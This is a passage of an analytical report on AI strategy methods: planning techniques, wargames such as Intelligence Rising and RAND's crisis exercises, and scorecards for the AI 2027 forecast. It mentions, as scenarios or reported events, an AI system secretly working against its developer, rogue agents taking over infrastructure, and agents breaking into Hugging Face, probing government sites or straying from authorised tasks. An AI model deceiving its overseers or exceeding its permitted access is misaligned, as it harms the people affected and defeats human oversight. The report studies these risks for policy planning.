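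There is little evidence that assumption-based planning improves decisions. In the 1993 report, Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove a planning method in the short term, and consider theirs a success because Army planners found it useful. Dewar later describes a manufacturer whose plans assumed that the economic boom of the late 1990s would continue. His team pointed out this assumption in late 2000, too late to help much, because markets fell before the company had fully considered what to do. The method still takes little enough effort to be worth trying on any AI plan, particularly one whose assumptions are already published.

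### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to AGI. Language models drafted their report, and the researchers who checked the drafts corrected recurring errors, including references to papers that didn't exist. The report reviews other people's work and doesn't simulate or score any strategies, so its advice is best treated as informed judgement that still needs testing.

The report sorts policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Some are worth having whether it comes in 2030 or 2050, or through a quite different technology. These include technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if it isn't.

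Different policies should also respond to different evidence. The report recommends basing security measures on the demonstrated capabilities of AI systems, even those not yet on sale, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can follow observed job losses and wage changes. But a government needs years to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so it has to build them before the losses start.

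The report says support for research, computing and skilled workers should continue whatever the timeline, because stopping and starting is expensive and could let competitors get ahead. This is the least convincing part of the sorting, because spending more on AI research could bring the danger forward if an intelligence explosion is close and alignment is unsolved. The policy looks robust if the goal is American leadership in every scenario, but much less so if the goal is avoiding catastrophe.

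Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers for deciding when to change course. A government that expects slow progress should revise its assumptions if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second trigger would be hard to observe from outside AI companies, which are best placed to measure it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that each company may hesitate to share the figure for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators.

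The report also warns against treating such events as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. Sarma and colleagues therefore want triggers to prompt a reassessment and leave the response open.

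That is sensible for a government facing an ambiguous test result, but a reassessment is also easy to postpone. Buterin's proposal that sceptics and worried people agree on warning signs in advance has the same problem. As a compromise, a law could require a public decision within, say, 60 days of a trigger, without specifying the decision. This would suit slow-moving dangers better than an intelligence explosion, which might be over before the deadline.

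### What resists scoring

The scores in the three-by-three table look more exact than anyone could justify. If the build-up scored 49 instead of 55 where verification works, its largest regret would rise to 31 and the slowdown would rank first. No analyst could defend a six-point difference when nobody has tried either strategy. The analysts can at least see that they should examine further how well defences would work in a world where a treaty was also possible.

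A single score can also stand for very different prospects. A score of 30 might mean a poor future that people survive, or a 30 per cent chance of a superb future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Both have the same regret, but most people wouldn't consider them equal, because survivors can try to improve a poor future, while extinction is irreversible. Analysts could give extinction a huge negative score, but then even a tiny difference in its probability would outweigh everything else in the table, and those probabilities are among the ones experts dispute most.

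Scores depend on whose interests count. A race that the United States wins may score well by American interests and very badly by Chinese ones, and a treaty has to be acceptable to both governments. RAND partly allows for this by calling a strategy robust only if it does reasonably well when judged by many different values. Analysts could draw up separate tables for survival, prosperity and freedom, and others from China's point of view. A strategy that did well in all of them would be very attractive. If none did, the tables would show what each strategy gives up.

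Some objections to a strategy aren't about its results. Two governments might secretly negotiate a treaty that makes almost everyone safer, and citizens could still object that nobody asked them. Ramez Naam's complaint that Plan A's controls are authoritarian would still apply even if the controls worked. To include that complaint in a table comparing strategies, an analyst would have to decide how many years of intrusive inspections are worth a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of extinction. Simulating more futures won't help with that decision, and voters may reasonably want to make it themselves.

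## What do role-playing exercises show about AI strategies?

Analysts who can't model how the Chinese government would respond to an American slowdown can ask people to play that government in a tabletop exercise and see how they react to the other players' moves. Prussian officers developed wargames to teach military strategy in the late eighteenth century, and people in business, medicine and politics later adopted the idea.

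### How a tabletop exercise works

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe an AI version that they had run at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. Each player takes a role, such as a president, a general or the head of a technology company, and tries to bring about the world which that person would want. A game lasts four to eight turns, and each turn covers one or two years. Within a turn, the game goes through four stages:

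1. The players negotiate with one another.
2. They choose private actions, such as starting a secret research project or spying on a rival.
3. They choose public actions, such as passing a law or announcing a treaty.
4. The facilitator, who acts as umpire, decides what happens as a result, sometimes with the help of a random number, and describes the new state of the world.

The players then hold a debrief. The facilitator reveals what was secret, and the players discuss how well they pursued their roles' goals, what surprised them and which of the facilitator's rulings they disagree with. Avin and colleagues consider this stage crucial because the rulings depend heavily on one person's view of the world.

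They also tell players to be realistic without being too cautious. About one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. If eight players each take two actions a turn for six turns, about ten of their 96 actions should be unlikely ones, which an author who always writes the most likely next step would leave out.

Role-playing exercises can produce odd results. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment was 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because they received a basic income. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. AGI existed, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

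The main advantage of a role-playing exercise over a written scenario is that some players are opponents who look for the plan's weak points. An author can check whether anyone in a story has a better move, but only finds the moves they think of. In an exercise testing the treaty in AI 2040, the Chinese player could hide chips, a company head could move researchers abroad, and the American president elected in 2032 could withdraw. An exercise can also drop the scenario's assumption that America will act wisely by having someone other than the plan's author play the president.

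Role-playing exercises add opponents but leave less time for analysis. Players have to choose in minutes and the umpire has to rule on the spot, while a scenario author can spend weeks working out whether a step makes sense. Exercises are therefore best at finding moves that an author missed, and a written scenario is better for examining whether those moves would work.

### Intelligence Rising

The game that Avin and colleagues describe became known as Intelligence Rising. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and from 2019 its designers gave it firmer rules. The version with fixed roles has eight players. Two lead the US government, two lead China's, and the other four are the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese company Tencent.

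Each organisation has a limited supply of AI "talent", which it can put into research or products, openly or in secret. A chart shows which technologies players must develop before others. Players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project to see whether it succeeds. A measure called "world chaos" tracks global instability, including the harm done when excitement about AI distracts governments from problems such as inequality.

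In almost all games, players kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced AI, even when they couldn't say what the next technology would be worth and even after earlier ones had turned out to be dangerous or destabilising. A long series of routine decisions about where to put researchers was therefore enough to make the race go wrong, even without a reckless move.

A simplified example shows why restraint is hard. Suppose two companies each have six units of talent and agree to keep three on safety work. A company rolls one die for each unit it assigns to a research project, and the project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A company that keeps the agreement has a 42 per cent chance of success. If it secretly moves all six units to the project, its chance rises to 67 per cent. Its rival can't see the change and has the same reason to cheat.

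Players often had to cooperate on safety and accept some limits on destabilising uses of AI for all of them to reach a good outcome. Cooperation was easier to arrange if they started early and built on it, were already inclined to cooperate, or recognised a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe technology nearing completion. A common threat sometimes led players to overlook earlier spying and sabotage. But waiting for one is a poor strategy, because the accident that persuades everyone to cooperate may also be the disaster they wanted to prevent.

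Some players struggled with the number of choices. As AI opened up more lines of research, they picked one at random or settled for the first that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues think this partly reflects the game's design but could also happen in reality if AI speeds up AI research. This is a plausible worry for a strategy that relies on leaders choosing carefully during an intelligence explosion.

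Avin and colleagues had played only a few games under the firmer rules when they described these patterns. Facilitators later looked back on 43 games over four years and drew similar lessons: races were destabilising, international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries. The larger number of games makes it less likely that a few unusual groups produced the patterns, although many of the same people designed, ran and interpreted the games.

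### The exercises behind AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project uses role-playing exercises mainly to improve its written scenarios, including AI 2027 and AI 2040. The main page of AI 2027 lists about 25 exercises, while the credits refer to more than a dozen, with hundreds of different people.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing for a recent session in Montréal, describes a scenario that begins in January 2028. A leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and writes code as well as the company's best engineers. The group plays out what follows month by month. Roles include the US government, China, the press and the public, with separate roles for the company's leaders and its safety team.

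It is useful to have separate players for the safety team and the leadership, because a single player acting for the whole company could quietly settle any disagreement about whether to keep using a suspicious system. With two players, the safety team has to persuade its bosses, go to the government or talk to the press. The same groups disagree over Agent-4 in AI 2027.

The exercises provide little independent evidence about which strategies work. AI 2027's foreword lists them among its sources but omits what the players did and how often a slowdown succeeded. Readers can't tell whether the leak and the divided committee came up in many games, in one, or in none because the writers invented them. A short record of each session's starting conditions, main decisions and ending would make the exercises much more useful to people outside the project.

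The umpire's speed is another problem. One player who had spent more than six hours in such an exercise wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies, and felt that the results were limited by how quickly the umpire could make decisions. This matters most for unusual plans, such as a new way of checking a treaty. The umpire has a few moments to decide whether the method works, but engineers might take years to find out.

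### RAND's exercises on sudden AI crises

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises put players in the middle of a crisis. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page. In a standard session, 10 to 16 people play advisers to the US president for two hours, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. It changes, usually for the worse, before the second and final turn.

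In RAND's exercises, nobody plays the enemy and staff write both turns in advance, so players can't provoke China into a new move or catch an AI system by surprise. This makes the exercises a weaker test of a whole strategy than Intelligence Rising, but a better test of whether officials would have the information and tools to carry one out.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions they ran that year. In the scenario, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker has taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

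In all four sessions, the first decision came down to who had attacked. The players wanted a different response to each suspect:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to stop further action, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| AI agents out of control | Lock down networks around the world quickly | Essential partner |

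A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. If it wrongly blames China in the first week, it may antagonise a country whose help it needs in the second. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and strengthening the defences of power stations and military communications. They also wanted the government to be able to trace such attacks much faster.

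The groups next failed when they tried to act. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines, but players doubted that the government could do so selectively, or even knew which machines were in use. Many belonged to private companies or came from abroad. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

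The groups also overlooked an assumption their plans depended on. All four recommended responses that needed close coordination with companies and other countries, but players in only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks needed for that coordination. A single careful group could have missed this too, which is a good reason to run the same crisis several times.

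### When players disagree about the danger

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis over a race to AGI. American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion trying to reach it within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

Over six sessions, the players divided according to what they thought AGI would do. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, even if this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

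This is useful evidence about why governments might race. The players had the same briefing, so further warnings about an arms race might not have changed many minds. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world can accept that racing is dangerous and still prefer it to losing. Players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage would last and whether the technical claims were true. Such claims are hard to judge when the company making them also wants public support.

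The largest of the three sets, ten sessions with 119 participants, dealt with biology. In the scenario described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better monitoring for new diseases, which a government could start on without settling that disagreement.

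### Exercises with European and Canadian officials

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila have run exercises in the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials acting as Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government helped fund, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

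In the first turn, the government has some power over FlowGPT's developer, but using it means admitting a mistake and harming a company it has promoted as a national champion. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. A strategy of pressuring FlowGPT's developer then fails, because criminals no longer need FlowGPT. The officials still had to protect hospitals, power stations and government systems, but they couldn't decide which to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were.

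The officials also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. They concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance, which gives some support to triggers that force a government to decide. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a full-day scenarios exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios immediately. It describes its findings as preliminary.

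### How far to trust the results

The findings of a role-playing exercise can result from the organisers' rules. In Intelligence Rising, players may keep unlocking technologies because a chart shows them what is left to unlock, as in a board game. Avin and colleagues also acknowledge that they speed up AI progress in the game, partly to make it more dramatic, and focus on powerful people. The game can still be useful, but if it offers players few other interesting things to do, their race towards AGI is weaker evidence about real companies.

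RAND's questions influence its answers in a similar way. The organisers set out to learn which capabilities and plans the players wish they had, so, unsurprisingly, each report lists them. Players in a two-hour discussion can also ask for a capability without giving anything up. If they had to choose between faster tracing of attacks and backup power systems, their list might be shorter and more informative.

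The choice of players also affects the results. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. RAND looked partly for people who already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, and they may take the danger more seriously than a typical Cabinet would. But one session consisted entirely of current and former officials and another had only one among its 12 players, so a concern raised in both is probably not limited to one profession.

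Even well-informed players can act only on their own idea of a role. Avin and colleagues found that many players knew roughly what an American president wants but much less about what the head of an AI laboratory wants. If an American analyst playing China's president rejects a treaty, the exercise shows what that analyst thinks China would do. Players also lose nothing by starting a war, and they answer to no voters, shareholders or generals.

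Memory is another source of error. The lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising rely on the experiences of the people who ran them, who may remember a dramatic betrayal better than a dull agreement. RAND uses dedicated notetakers, which is better, although they record not only what players ask for but also what the discussion seems to imply the players need. Rich Girven, one of RAND's authors, describes the reports as evidence about how human reasoning works. This is sensible because four sessions can show how officials think about a rogue AI but not how one would behave.

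Results from a small number of groups also depend heavily on chance. If 47 per cent of all possible groups would make a certain choice, four out of four would still make it about 5 per cent of the time. The share that gives about the same chance of a unanimous result is 74 per cent for ten groups and 93 per cent for 43. These figures assume that organisers choose groups at random and keep the rules the same, but RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between sessions.

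### What recurs across different games

A finding deserves more confidence if it appears in games with different rules, because a quirk of one design is less likely to explain it.

| | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency | European exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opposes the players | Other players | A prepared script | A prepared script |
| Time covered | 4 to 16 years | About a week | Two stages of one crisis |
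| Problem with cooperation | Harder to establish if it starts late | No ready channel to China | Negotiations too slow |

The best-supported finding is that countries should start cooperating before a crisis. In Intelligence Rising, agreements were easier to establish early. In the Robot Insurgency sessions, every group wanted help from China and thought a private channel set up beforehand would make that help easier to get. The European officials wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. None of this shows that China would agree, but opening a channel is much easier than signing a treaty and would be useful under most of the strategies discussed so far.

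Governments also depended on AI companies for information in both sets of RAND exercises. The European officials had to rely on a developer's account of its own model, and the American players thought they might need AI companies' help to analyse the rogue agents. The two sets are only partly independent evidence for this finding, because they share a format and RAND staff wrote both reports. It is still believable because the companies employ much of the relevant talent.

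Players felt pressure to race in both Intelligence Rising and RAND's Two Moonshots sessions. Those in Intelligence Rising kept advancing even when they didn't know what they would gain, while those in Two Moonshots disagreed about whether being first would matter. These results give reason to expect strong pressure to race, but they don't show that every government would give in to it.

Organisers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues plan to run the Robot Insurgency again, and may give players the ability to trace the attack quickly. They could give it to ten of 20 groups, chosen at random. Suppose eight of those ten avoided a confrontation with China, compared with three of the other ten. If the ability made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The result would still concern people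 playing a game, but it would test whether a particular capability changes their decisions. Asking players which capabilities they wish they had does not test that.

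## How reliable are scenarios and the judgements people draw from them?

Each added step makes a scenario less likely, so a story of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely, has an 11 per cent chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). But detail makes a story easier to picture, and people tend to think that what they can picture is likely.

The 11 per cent applies to that exact story, and events might reach the same ending by other routes. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, acknowledged in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true. But he said that working out the details gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even when a particular one is unlikely. This is a good reason to write detailed scenarios, though readers may still believe them too much.

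### Why a detailed story seems likely

The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They told 142 students about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

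Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension.

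No forecaster saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment shows how a story affects people who read only that story, as most readers of AI 2027 probably do.

People make this mistake less often when they think in numbers of cases rather than percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave the combination the higher figure. When they asked another group how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent did. A scenario author could ask readers to imagine 100 futures in which an AI company discovers that its system is deceiving it, and say in how many somebody leaks the evidence.

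Even briefly imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that the first group thought a Carter win more likely than the second group did. Someone who spends months writing a scenario imagines its ending far more thoroughly than Carroll's participants did, but also has more time to notice the scenario's flaws.

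Writing several scenarios is the usual remedy for believing too strongly in one, but it can lead people to overestimate the scenarios' combined probability. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had people judge the chances of various futures for Canada and Japan and work through detailed scenarios of how each might come about. Afterwards, their probabilities added up to more than one, even though only one of the futures could happen. The effect was stronger among the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and had generally been the better forecasters. Their open-mindedness seems to have made every story more believable to them.

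Suppose an official gives a treaty a 20 per cent chance, a race 50 per cent and slow AI progress 30 per cent. After reading a vivid account of each, the official raises the figures to 35, 60 and 40, which add up to 135. Dividing each by 1.35 brings the total back to 100, with the figures now at about 26, 44 and 30 per cent. The estimate for the treaty is still six points higher than before, and the arithmetic can't show whether the official learned something about treaties or just read a better story about them.

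### When scenarios help

Other experiments found benefits. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because when people are 90 per cent sure that a range contains the answer, they are wrong much more often than one time in ten. But a range can also be too wide to be useful, so a researcher would have to compare the students' ranges with what eventually happened to know whether their judgement had improved.

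Scenario planning may also make people less sensitive to wording. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, tested about 250 management students for framing bias, which occurs when someone chooses differently because a project is described as succeeding 60 per cent of the time instead of failing 40 per cent of the time. Students who had gone through a full scenario process showed less of this bias. This would be useful in AI strategy, since Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift experts' forecasts for the same AI milestone by 10 to 15 years.

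Students may not behave like experienced officials, though. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied how professionals judged long-term investments. After considering one scenario, the professionals judged an investment more favourably if it did well in that scenario and less favourably if it did badly. After considering several, they tended to prefer flexible investments.

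This result may be the most relevant one for AI policy. An official who reads only AI 2027 may come to favour policies that would have helped in that scenario, while one who also reads *Slow Burn*, the British government's scenario in which progress stalls, may look for policies that are easier to reverse.

Overall, the evidence is still thin. *Types of Scenario Planning and Their Effectiveness* (Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette, *Futures*, 2023), a review of earlier reviews, found little firm evidence about which kinds of scenario planning work. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence that the method counters bias "mixed". None of the experiments described here tested strategies for advanced AI, but they suggest some simple precautions. Readers can write down their probabilities before opening a scenario, check afterwards that the figures still add up to 100 per cent, and read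 at least one scenario in which their preferred policy would be a mistake.

### How the 2021 scenario turned out

Researchers can also check scenarios against events. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, has a very good reputation. "He got it all right," Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a wave of AI-generated propaganda, which didn't appear.

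Both events that Kokotajlo misdated came sooner than he thought. A company that planned around his date for export controls would have had over a year less to prepare than it expected.

Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and was introducing it to his readers, so he had a reason to praise Kokotajlo's record. Selection is also a problem, because people remember the scenario that succeeded. If 50 people each wrote a scenario, and each scenario had a 5 per cent chance of looking impressive five years later by luck, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one did. Kokotajlo's scenario contained many specific claims, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its success. But a better test is whether the same person can write another successful scenario.

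### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They gave each measurable prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

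| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion |
| Investors value the leading company at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that figure by October |
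| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |

The 65 per cent figure depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating the result. This method gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent.

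The forecast for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was even harder to grade. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical AI 2027 trajectory from the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the group had published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph with the error, so there is a fair case for grading progress against either one.

In AI 2027, progress takes off during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after the scenario was published. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 49 months after publication, or from December 2027 to about May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

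By July 2026 the group thought the pace was nearer 75 per cent. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of roughly 70 to 90 per cent. The group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing which predictions were counted.

A pace below 1 is less of a failure than it seems, because the scenario was faster than its authors expected. According to the AI Futures Project, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median dates were later. In a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of rival predictions, one author put the scenario at about the 80th percentile for speed, which implies about a one in five chance that events would move at least as fast. Many people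 understandably took the scenario's title as a forecast, so it would have been very useful to include this information there.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Participants in a separate survey expected a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, against an actual 81 per cent, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster improvement on benchmarks. That forecasters overestimated the scores but underestimated revenue suggests that benchmark progress and commercial progress are only loosely connected.

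### What the grades can miss

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. It argued that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, because the intelligence explosion depends on it. The authors' own assessment put progress on that measure at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace.

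Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had predicted that AI's speed-up of research would rise from 1.2 times to 1.4 times, and later decided that it had risen from 1.05 to 1.25. The speed-up would have grown by the full 0.2 they predicted, but measuring from the original starting point of 1.2 would show only a quarter of that increase.

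The reply's point about the rate of change is fair, but the authors concede that they had overestimated how useful AI already was to researchers in early 2025. A forecast that starts from a wrong estimate can easily be wrong later, even if its growth rate is right.

A forecast can also be accurate on most measures but wrong on the one that matters most. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Alexander's account of an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She was nearly right about spending on AI and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Alexander puts the real figure at 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms would become nearly four times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

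Another reader of that post pointed out that nobody can score claims about alignment the way they score a benchmark. The authors reported that AI companies had written rules for their models' behaviour, as the scenario describes, but admitted that this was easy to predict because the companies were already doing it. The scenario's central claim is that a later system will secretly work against the company that made it. Nobody can score that claim, and a company might discover that it was true only after relying on the system.

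A reader of the blog Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 tells two stories. In the first, life continues fairly normally until early 2027, and in the second, AI quickly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions about the first don't show that the second will happen. The blog made a related point, that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect slower, messier change predict much the same things until AI becomes very strong. Lifland thinks some evidence will appear before then, but that people will need to interpret it carefully.

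If people who expect explosive AI progress and people who expect slower progress had both given the events of 2025 a 60 per cent chance, those events should not change anyone's opinion about which group is right. If the second group had instead given them a 40 per cent chance, someone who started undecided should now favour the first group's view by only 60 to 40. An accurate first year is therefore modest evidence for a scenario's ending, unless people who doubted the ending had predicted a different first year.

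Sceptics have made mistakes too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. The AI 2027 author who replied thought this prediction was more likely than not to be right. But in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A strict marker might give Alpoge some of the credit, but both predictions now look much too cautious.

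### A forecast that changed within three months

In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of AI 2027. This was another surprise, because AI 2027 had done worst on a closely related measure, which the February grading had put far behind the scenario.

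In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had put the chance of such an acceleration (1.7 or more by November) at less than 4 per cent. All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

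A result to which a model gave such a low probability is a good reason to doubt the model. Suppose a reader was 70 per cent sure of the model in August, and that a better model would have given the November result a 30 per cent chance. The reader should now be only about 24 per cent sure of the original model. Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know where the model went wrong, so their new dates rely partly on simpler extrapolations.

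METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3 and 80 per cent of the increase came from AI, AI alone would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2, which would be much less startling.

Kokotajlo's dates had already moved several times. He and his co-authors grew more cautious during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a government can't rebuild its strategy every quarter, so it needs plans that would still make sense after the next revision.

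Zvi Mowshowitz reacted to the November estimate with less certainty. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agreed that dates should move closer but thought that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback in case progress takes longer.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the defence news site Defense One that experts outside the group were changing their minds too. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave it about 20 per cent. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, and that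 the US should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a treaty. Their agreement is reassuring for planners because some decisions don't have to wait until forecasters settle on a date.

### Did companies and governments behave as expected?

A scenario can get the technology right and still be useless for strategy if it gets people's responses wrong. The events of 2026 allow an early comparison with AI 2027, but the most important decisions in that scenario come in the autumn of 2027.

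| Question | In AI 2027 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies slow down? | The leading company faces the choice in October 2027, after a leak | OpenAI paused some training twice, then released new models |
| Does the White House step in? | It creates a committee that can order a slowdown | It signed a voluntary accord with six companies |
| Does China centralise its AI projects? | Yes, in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

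OpenAI slowed down sooner than AI 2027 might lead a reader to expect. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). In September it paused training again after other agents probed US government websites, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

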